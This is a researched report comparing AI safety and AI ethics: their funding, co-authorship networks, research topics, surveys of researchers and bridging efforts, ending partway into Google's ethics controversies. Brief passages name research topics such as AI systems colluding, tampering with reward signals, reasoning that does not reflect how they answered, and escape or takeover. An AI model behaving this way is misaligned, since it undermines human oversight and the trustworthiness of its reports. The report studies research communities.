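DAIR launched with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. Rockefeller gave nearly $200,000 of this, according to its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). By July 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League had raised at least $1.9 million from five foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

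The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. NSF and Amazon each intended to provide about $10 million over three years, according to an NSF official in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The last round, in 2022, offered up to $9.5 million to 13 university projects, on subjects such as speech recognition, graduate admissions and risk scores in juvenile courts. NSF allowed each project up to $1 million over three years, as much as Ford gave DAIR in 2021.

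NSF later made a similar arrangement for AI safety. It announced $20 million for research in 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy paid $5 million.

European organisations were in a weaker financial position. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 14 foundations, was supporting 30 organisations in 2023. Many said they would have to sharply cut or stop their AI work once their grants ran out, according to the fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). Some could offer staff only short contracts.

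The review also described a stall in the United States. An expert at the MacArthur Foundation recalled a surge of interest around 2017 and another in 2020, when protests over police killings led several foundations to connect AI with racial bias. Hardly any new funders had appeared since. The slowdown seems to have begun before the public argument over extinction, so that argument is unlikely to have caused it. In Europe, the excitement over ChatGPT was helping, because it gave programme managers a reason to raise AI with their trustees.

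In November 2023 ten foundations announced a much larger sum, which the Ford Foundation put at more than $200 million, to reduce harm from AI and promote its responsible use. The announcement gave no timetable and did not separate new money from old. It called its examples "ongoing work", so the foundations might have spent some of the $200 million anyway.

Omidyar Network was the first to say how much it would give, committing $30 million that December. Axios reported in *Scoop* that the money would put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Participants in focus groups commissioned by Omidyar had wanted action on racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property first. Still, one of the first recipients would use the money to hold public "AI Alignment Assemblies", a name that takes the term "alignment" from AI safety.

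The table compares the main sums. An estimate for a whole field can include grants that are not in the other rows, and each grant appears under the year the donor announced or approved it.

| Year | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Whole field: about $9M | Luminate, Hoffman, Knight and Hewlett: $26M to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, spread over 2017 to 2022 |
| 2019 | Effective altruist donors: about $40M | Ford: $0.21M to the Algorithmic Justice League |
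| 2020 | Whole field: $10M to $50M | Ford: $0.20M to the Algorithmic Justice League. NSF and Amazon: about $20M, in three rounds from 2020 to 2022 |
| 2021 | Buterin: $665M on paper, about $500M in cash, to the Future of Life Institute | Ford: $1.00M to DAIR, $0.57M to the Algorithmic Justice League, $0.30M to AI for the People. MacArthur: $1.00M to DAIR, $0.20M to AI for the People |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy: $62.1M for technical research, excluding evaluations. FTX Future Fund: about $32M | Rockefeller: nearly $0.2M to DAIR |
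| 2023 | Open Philanthropy: about $46M. Survival and Flourishing Fund: about $30M. Long-Term Future Fund: about $4.3M | Ford: $1.33M to the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.10M to DAIR. MacArthur: $0.50M to the Algorithmic Justice League, $0.35M to AI for the People. Knight: $30M to Georgetown. Ten foundations: over $200M pledged |

### DAIR and two safety organisations

To compare grants fairly, we have to convert each into money per year. In 2021 Ford and MacArthur each gave DAIR $1 million. MacArthur's grant was for two years, or $500,000 a year. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* shows that Ford's grant ran for 30 months, from October 2021 to March 2024, which works out to $400,000 a year. Together the grants provided about $0.9 million a year. Ford's grant is usually described as three years' support, which would put the total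 at about $0.83 million a year.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy granted $6.9 million to Epoch and $4.0 million to the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised that year's statement on extinction risk. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records the second grant. The two grants were roughly eight times and four and a half times DAIR's annual income from Ford and MacArthur, but neither had a stated term, so neither should be treated as one year's money.

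Epoch's next general support grant, in February 2025, was $4.1 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. If the 2023 grant had to last until then, it provided about $3.8 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in November 2022. Another $1.4 million followed in February 2023, mostly for a philosophy fellowship and competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy added $1.9 million, which it expected to cover about a year. With a fourth grant, the total came to $12.5 million over roughly two years.

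| Recipient | Donors counted | Total | Approximate period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Ford and MacArthur | $2.0M | 2 to 2½ years from 2021 | $0.9M |
| Epoch | Open Philanthropy | $6.9M | 22 months from April 2023 | $3.8M |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $12.5M | 2 years from November 2022 | $6.2M |

Under these grants, Epoch received eight times as much as DAIR in total but four times as much per year, while the Center received four and a half times as much in total and seven times as much per year. Including DAIR's other donors narrows both yearly gaps. If DAIR's $3.7 million in launch money also lasted 30 months, it had about $1.5 million a year. On that assumption, the Center had about four times as much from one donor, and Epoch about two and a half times as much.

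These are some of the better-funded organisations in AI safety, so they don't represent the whole field. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's was $25,000. Many independent safety researchers had less funding than DAIR.

### Why the totals don't compare

The biggest problem is deciding what to count. Estimates of what universities and government research agencies contributed to AI safety in a normal year range from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure includes only academics with ties to effective altruism, while the high one also includes those working on related subjects, such as making machine learning systems more reliable.

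AI ethics can be defined even more broadly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that foundations had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI, but its article discussed "ethical A.I." together with "technology for good". It also covered $148 million from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, to help young scientists apply AI in their research, and $40 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to help charities use AI and data. If such projects count, AI ethics received much more money than AI safety, but it received much less if only organisations like DAIR are included. The 2023 pledge of $200 million is also hard to classify, because one of its five aims was to use AI for public benefit.

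Even counts of one donor's grants can disagree. The $46 million figure for Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants covers AI safety in general, while the $43.4 million in *Brief analysis* covers only technical research and excludes evaluations. The difference would leave only $2.6 million for policy, evaluations and everything else. That is implausibly little, so the two counts probably classified some grants differently.

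NSF and Amazon jointly funded fairness projects, but the award budgets in NSF's public list of these projects leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. Adding up those budgets therefore underestimates what the researchers received.

Salaries are a bigger gap in the grant records. A law professor who writes about biased algorithms is paid by her university, so her work may never appear in a foundation's records. A researcher at a small non-profit usually needs a grant to cover their salary. Since the committee chairs at the first FAT* included many law professors, grant totals probably understate funding for AI ethics more than funding for the independent part of AI safety.

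Companies also paid researchers in both communities but did not publish separate budgets for them. By a rough estimate, safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture cost $32 million a year around 2023, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. This figure multiplies guessed team sizes by about twice a typical salary, to allow for taxes, offices and other costs. It excludes the computing power that companies promised to safety teams. A similar estimate for responsible AI teams, which reviewed products for fairness, privacy and social harm, would add to the ethics community's total.

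### Rich donors and technology companies

Most of AI safety's regular philanthropic money came from a handful of people. If Moskovitz and Tuna had changed their minds in 2023, few other donors could have replaced them. Such funding could end suddenly, as FTX's already had. The Center for AI Safety got more notice. In October 2023, five months after the Center's statement on extinction, Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of its support until then, gave it $1.9 million and called this an "exit grant".

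A dominant donor can also change what researchers work on. In 2024, 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which sorted most grants by title alone. Most of those grants came from Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on testing language models. The analyst worried that researchers would learn exactly when AI became dangerous without learning how to make it safe.

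Critics of AI ethics worried instead about money from the companies whose products its researchers studied. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure this funding. They listed the tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and counted anyone with at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015 as working in that area. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for mentions of money or jobs from 14 technology companies.

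Of the 49 professors who qualified, 33 had published enough about their funding to be classified. Nineteen of those 33 (58 percent) had won research money or awards directly from one of the companies. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted student fellowships and any past employment, including internships and consulting, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

The 58 percent counts only professors whose funding was known. If none of the 16 others had taken company money, the share would be 39 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 71 percent. Company funding was just as common among AI professors in general. Of the 83 whose funding was known, 48 had received it, which is also 58 percent. The sample left out lawyers and social scientists, who probably had fewer chances to win industry grants.

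Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a professor who needs money will drift towards questions a company is happy to fund, such as technical fixes for bias, even if nobody applies pressure. They don't claim that the companies meant to corrupt anyone. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for a great deal of sound research while steering it away from the effects of smoking, though they admit the comparison is imperfect. The study's weakness is that it measures who received money but doesn't test whether the money changed their papers.

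Their other examples are mixed. Google and other large technology companies sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, yet its first proceedings included *Gender Shades*, which embarrassed Microsoft and IBM. Abdalla and Abdalla also list the NSF programme among the industry's responses to bad publicity, but Amazon had no say in which projects won. Amazon could still benefit from its association with the programme, and it offered to advise the winners.

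The suspicion applies more to university computer scientists than to campaigners. Gebru founded DAIR to do research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence" (DAIR, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*, 2021). Only one of the organisations that the European AI & Society Fund supported reported accepting corporate donations. Instead, they relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the German foundation Bosch, and several worried about strategic reviews at some of those funders. Like AI safety organisations, they depended on a few large funders, but they had less money.

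AI safety also received company money. OpenAI is one of Abdalla and Abdalla's 14 companies, so every safety researcher it employed would count as having a financial tie. The philanthropic money came from technology too, through Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency. The European review blamed Silicon Valley money for helping to spread talk of existential risk, and described the Future of Life Institute as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation. That description of the institute's funding looks wrong, or at least badly out of date, because Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and Buterin's tokens raised about 50 times as much.

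Apart from NSF, the main donors to the two communities barely overlapped. Ford and MacArthur came to AI through civil rights and social justice, while Open Philanthropy and Tallinn came to it through catastrophic risk. Grants to the Center for AI Safety therefore probably seldom used money that DAIR would otherwise have received. The two communities could still have competed for new donors, since a newly rich engineer who became interested in AI could have given to either.

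### The money in 2026

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Its published grants for AI safety and related work came to about $400 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2023. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general and leaves out unpublished grants.

Forecasts for 2026 are higher still, including about $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These are rough guesses, and the Longview figure is just double what it moved in the first half of the year. If the OpenAI Foundation does give that much, AI safety will depend on a technology company's fortunes in much the way that Abdalla and Abdalla feared for AI ethics. The foundation's plans also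 cover AI's effects on young people, which many AI ethics researchers would consider part of their field.

On the other side, ten foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). Unlike the 2023 pledge, this one has a timetable, averaging $100 million a year. Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard belong to both coalitions, so adding the two pledges together may count some of the same spending twice.

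Humanity AI's purposes are also broad. Members must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. The coalition's shared fund has so far announced a little over $18 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. It awarded $8 million to its first 12 organisations and reserved $10 million for an open call. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI received $500,000 each. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found the Partnership in 2016, and some of its non-profit members accused it of giving the companies legitimacy.

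Even if all of Humanity AI's average annual spending counts as AI ethics, Coefficient's published grants for 2025 were about four times as large. DAIR's funding from Ford and MacArthur has grown only modestly, from about $0.9 million in 2021 to about $1.15 million a year now. Ford's current grant is $1.25 million for 21 months, according to the Ford Foundation's *General Support*, and MacArthur's is $800,000 for 22 months, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*.

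## How separate were the two in their research, and who tried to join them?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly wrote papers with people who leaned towards their own side, and the two groups mostly took money from different donors. But they worked on several of the same problems, and most AI researchers worked on neither subject. Attempts to bring the communities together began by 2019, well before the public quarrel of 2023, and have had modest results.

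### Who wrote papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. Four covered AI and machine learning, five covered language processing, and three were specialist meetings, including FAccT and AIES. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Then they used a language model to discard papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442.

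Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety papers, those with only ethics keywords as ethics papers, and those with both as mixed. The two sides were almost equal in size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. Another 609 papers were mixed.

Next they drew a network with a tie between any two people who had written a paper together. Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. For example, five safety researchers and five ethics researchers might have ten ties, with four between safety researchers, four between ethics researchers, and two between the groups. Eight of the ten ties are within a group, so homophily is 80 percent.

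Whether 80 percent is high depends on what chance would give. Ten people form 45 possible pairs. With five researchers from each community, 20 of those pairs are within the same community, so random ties would give about 44 percent. With nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher, 36 pairs are within the same community, so random ties would give 80 percent and the same result would not be evidence of separation.

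Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were between members of the same community (homophily). Of the ties that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. So of every 100 ties, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. Roytburg and Miller don't report the level expected by chance, but an estimate from their other figures is that about 51 ties in 100 would have stayed within a community if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

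Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations were between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This is hard to believe given their own count of 4,564 authors, of whom 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics, and 51 percent mixed.

The result also conflicts with the labelling method. A joint paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so someone with only safety keywords can't have a joint paper with someone who has only ethics keywords. Yet 17 in 100 ties are reported to join the two sides. The most likely explanation is that authors with both kinds of keywords were counted on whichever side they leaned towards. If so, the 83.1 percent refers to ties between people who leaned the same way, many of whom had also worked on the other side's subjects.

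Co-authors share keywords on their joint papers, which also inflates the result. Two people who write a safety paper together are both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers, whatever else they publish, so some homophily would appear even if nobody cared about the divide.

Still, the authors did specialise. If each had picked subjects at random, in proportion to the number of papers of each kind, 59 percent of those with two papers and 81 percent of those with three would have been mixed. The actual figure for everyone with two or more was 51 percent. Even that may be too high, because the keywords were crude. "Validation" and "explainability" counted as safety terms, so an ethics paper on explaining credit decisions could easily look mixed.

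The paper's abstract also claims that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities, but the results behind this claim concern authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 228 people, lay on 88.1 percent of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. So the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics, since in most fields a few people write with many others.

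The chains were only slightly longer across the divide. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected even less often, at 15.0 percent, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher.

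### What did each side study?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) read 3,550 titles and abstracts to look for shared problems, which keywords can't reveal when people describe the same problem in different words. For ethics, they used 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 others, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

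They listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety, and one member of the team gave each paper up to three labels. They counted a problem as shared if papers from one community often fitted a label written for the other.

Some problems belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers studied people's ability to contest automated decisions, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and the unequal effects of environmental damage. Safety researchers studied systems that improve themselves, collude with one another, or tamper with the reward signals that train them, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involved affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost never did.

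Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list seven shared problems. In five of them the difference in approach is easy to see:

| Shared problem | Main interest in AI ethics | Main interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Monitoring and controlling the model |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fairness and equitable outcomes | Robustness, misuse and dangerous capabilities |
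| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Unknown training data | Where data came from, copyright and abusive content | What a model memorises and can do |
| Data that changes after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether its performance drops |

The other two are poorly specified systems and malicious use, which ethics researchers took up mostly from 2024.

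Both communities might want to know why a hiring model rejects applicants. An ethics researcher would use the explanation to help a rejected applicant appeal and to show who was responsible, while a safety researcher would use it to help the company find the fault before the model rejected anyone. The same technical method might serve both purposes, so this is an obvious place for joint work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the meaning of the abstracts year by year and found that the two collections were becoming more alike. Safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. They warn that researchers may be using the same AI tools to write, which would make their prose more uniform. Language models had also become a common subject of study, and that alone could make the abstracts sound similar.

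An earlier review by the same pair fits the period up to 2023 better. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes 383 peer-reviewed safety papers published up to 1 November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical technique. This helps correct the idea that safety researchers wrote mainly about extinction. But a researcher who fears extinction may write a paper on interpretability without mentioning that fear, and peer-reviewed articles were never the main place to argue about extinction.

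Much of that argument took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but both large studies leave out forums and blogs. Roytburg and Miller also exclude preprints, papers posted online before peer review. These gaps probably affect AI safety more than AI ethics, since the newest safety work often appeared in those places first.

Another difficulty is that both collections run into 2025. Roytburg and Miller also start only in 2020 and combine all six years in one network, so their results can't show how separate the communities were in 2018 or whether they moved apart during the public quarrel of 2023.

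### How did AI safety make knowledge outside the journals?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the part of AI safety that conference papers don't show. They borrow the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term "epistemic culture" for the habits by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on. They describe four places where this happened: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

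They begin with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club and finds people debating it online. She decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she uses the same forums to read papers about making those models safer. Then she notices that the community where she found her reading, friends and career is also influencing journalists and governments.

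*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes how this worked in more detail. 80,000 Hours directed young people to jobs, including alignment work at OpenAI. Funders paid for fellowships, such as the philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. Professional forecasters predicted when a model would reach a given test score, and if a model reached it early, some people took that as a reason to spend more on safety. That reasoning is sound only if they also lowered their estimates when progress was slow.

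Prize competitions offered up to $1 million, shared among the winners, for solving technical problems. Organisers increasingly attached them to academic computer science conferences, which brought safety problems to people who had never read the forums. Newcomers often had no link to effective altruism, but Ahmed argues that they still had to go through institutions its members had built.

An agenda could spread quickly through a network like this and go unchallenged by outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about the whole field, suggesting that researchers escaped academia's burdens but perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

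The AI safety community was less uniform than this suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Ahmed also notes that safety researchers had a category called "systemic safety", which included privacy and algorithmic bias, so AI safety at least nominally covered part of the AI ethics agenda.

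Ahmed is less convincing about motives. She describes existential risk as a concern about a future hundreds of years away, but many people in AI safety feared a catastrophe within their own lifetimes. The research team also deliberately left AI ethics out of the study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that nobody has done an equivalent study of the AI ethics community. That community too had its own conferences, funders and shared assumptions, so the findings can't show that AI safety was the more closed of the two.

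### Did most AI researchers belong to either side?

Very few AI papers were about either subject. At the nine general conference series in Roytburg and Miller's collection, about 5 percent of papers passed both filters. The filters will have missed some, but even if the true share were twice as high, 90 percent of papers would be about other subjects.

Surveys show what the rest of the field thought. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they emailed, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each rated the importance of five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important).

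The researchers surveyed did not side clearly with either community. Their five highest-rated issues came from both agendas: bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Most issues scored around 2.5, so respondents thought nearly everything mattered. Hiring bias scored about 0.3 points lower, and the researchers cared less than the American public about aligning AI with human values.

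In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents wanted AI safety to receive higher priority. However, Zhang and colleagues had defined AI safety broadly, so a respondent could agree while thinking only of unreliable cars. Several of the survey's authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to the AI safety community. Only 17 percent of those contacted replied, and people who already cared about such questions were probably more likely to do so.

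Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* and found them split almost exactly in half on questions about the importance of AGI. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and many guessed badly. For example, they overestimated how many colleagues thought that larger models could solve real-world problems. Researchers who misjudged their own field this much may also have misjudged who belonged to which camp.

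*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, which took place in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, giving each participant two of four versions of the question. On every version, a majority put the chance at 5 percent or more, and between 38 and 51 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

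*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives more detail on one version of the question, which 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Even the median is five times the 1 percent risk in the earlier example, where spending on safety looked like a bargain without counting future people.

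Grace and colleagues also asked the same researchers about eleven troubling scenarios, and more than half of the respondents found over half of the scenarios substantially or extremely concerning. Many respondents feared both extinction and present harms, though they worked on other topics, so the survey gives little support to the idea of a field divided between people who fear one and people who fear the other.

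Some of them may not have known the arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. The paper treats this as a gap in knowledge. It could equally be that people who find the idea silly don't bother to learn its vocabulary, and one survey isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

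### Who tried to bring them together?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the tension:

- **Radical confrontation.** Each side tries to discredit the other, as in the talk of ghost stories and "pet issues".
- **Disengagement.** Researchers avoid the subject, often by saying that they want to concentrate on technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** The two share a conference or a committee but hold separate sessions and never discuss their differences.
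- **Critical bridging.** They state openly what they disagree about and work together where they can.

They favour critical bridging and would start with shared problems such as interpretability, leaving aside people's deeper beliefs. But they concede that confrontation is sometimes useful, because a compromise might help a company look responsible without changing what it does.

Early attempts to join the two came from researchers who thought the division was a mistake. In a short 2019 article, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the connections between near-term and long-term concerns deserved more attention. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the distinction conflated four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. For example, a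 person might study today's systems because of effects that could take decades to appear, and neither label would suit that work.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more practical proposal in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. One person might want independent audits of AI systems to catch racial bias and another to catch deception, and both could support a law requiring them.

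None of this prevented the quarrel of 2023. The attempt to replace the vocabulary had little success. Häggström was still asking people to drop "near term" and "long term" in 2024, as were Bristow and colleagues. Stix and Maas's approach has a better record. Bristow and colleagues list several open letters as examples of broad collaboration, including calls to cover general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, to restrict non-consensual deepfakes, and to protect independent researchers who test AI models. These letters are the kind of limited agreement that Stix and Maas had in mind, though the signatories may not have known about their paper.

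Bristow and colleagues also suggest that institutions give different teams responsibility for different risks, and that researchers test disputed claims where possible, such as the claim that the two agendas compete for attention. They also ask people to become "surprising validators", who publicly agree with the other side when it is right. An ethics researcher might admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, or a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss bias. This could be uncomfortable, and Bristow and colleagues thought the subject sensitive enough to withhold the names of everyone who had commented on their draft.

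Another way to join the communities is to define one as part of the other. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include *Gender Shades*. They acknowledge that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

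Some safety researchers strongly opposed such a merger. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024) that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred people to say exactly what worries them. Others feared that American conservatives would come to see all safety work as "woke AI". Yudkowsky has a point, since a shared name doesn't settle how to divide a budget and can make it harder to see which problem received the money.

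The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) set out to give the two communities a common venue. Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide appeared in the second volume of its conference proceedings in July 2026. But they complain that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, which is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call coexistence. Roytburg and Miller recommend sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Counting the IASEAI papers with authors from both communities would be a better test of the association's success than its name or attendance.

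By 2026 the two communities also faced stronger opponents. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions, including accelerationists, a "tech right" that wants American dominance in AI, and populist conservatives who distrust the companies. Some people in AI safety wanted more allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader base and describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

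In a 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent critics of the case for existential risk, agreed with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They still believe that AI will be "only" as important as the industrial revolution and that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and harmful to the cause of safety. Their main example of underspending is pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments ignored most such advice, and even after COVID they paid for only a fraction of what was needed.

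They also worry about cyberattacks that spread from one system to another, and think it at least worth studying whether swarms of AI agents could take over the internet. In their view, AI makes existing dangers worse, so society should strengthen its defences against them. They object when safety researchers treat an AI-assisted biological attack as an alignment problem.

The essay is too recent to have produced any joint work. On its terms, safety and ethics researchers could both support better pandemic defences and secure computer networks without agreeing on whether a machine might escape human control. A larger alliance would be harder because Narayanan and Kapoor want the safety community to abandon the warning that many of its members consider most important.

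## What happened to the ethics teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter?

Responsible AI teams criticised their own employers' products, which put their jobs at more risk than those of academics who criticised those products. From late 2020, several of those employers stopped tolerating the criticism. By November 2023, Google had parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, and Meta, Twitter and Microsoft had closed four teams between them. The evidence suggests the main reasons were that managers wanted to launch products quickly, control what their researchers published and cut costs. There is very little evidence that AI safety teams pushed the ethics teams out.

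### Google's ethics council

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, and the following spring it asked outsiders for advice on applying them. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced a council of eight people in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

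James's views on transgender people, immigration and the environment caused an outcry. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reported that Acquisti turned down his seat, saying the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who called herself a liberal, had committed to staying. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council and said it was "going back to the drawing board".

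Some critics thought the council would have achieved little even without James. MIT Technology Review asked about a dozen experts what had gone wrong, and several discussed the council's power. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needed the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change research or products. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, compared having only one philosopher on the council to having only one lawyer on a legal council.

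Ethics at a technology company can mean the daily work of finding and reducing harm, such as running a bias test. It can also mean deciding whether a product is so unjust that the company should abandon it. Jake Metcalf, who studied technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, thought companies found ethics so difficult because they were happy with the daily work but terrified of that decision.

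Employees had more power over Google than its council did, and had already pushed the company into dropping a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. People who cared about AI ethics disagreed over whom Google should listen to, and the employees' petition was part of that argument and had nothing to do with a rival safety agenda.

### What did "Stochastic Parrots" argue?

In October 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and other researchers submitted a paper on large language models to the FAccT conference. Published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper asks whether such models can be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's later GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Google's Switch-C soon had about 1.6 trillion, some 4,600 times as many as BERT. The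 amount of training text had grown only about 47 times, from 16 to 745 gigabytes, but it was already far more than anyone could read.

Bender and colleagues begin the paper with energy use, citing an estimate by Emma Strubell's team that training one model, including a search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The 284-tonne figure was an extreme case. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the same team estimated that training BERT once emitted about 0.65 tonnes, less than a four-hundredth as much.

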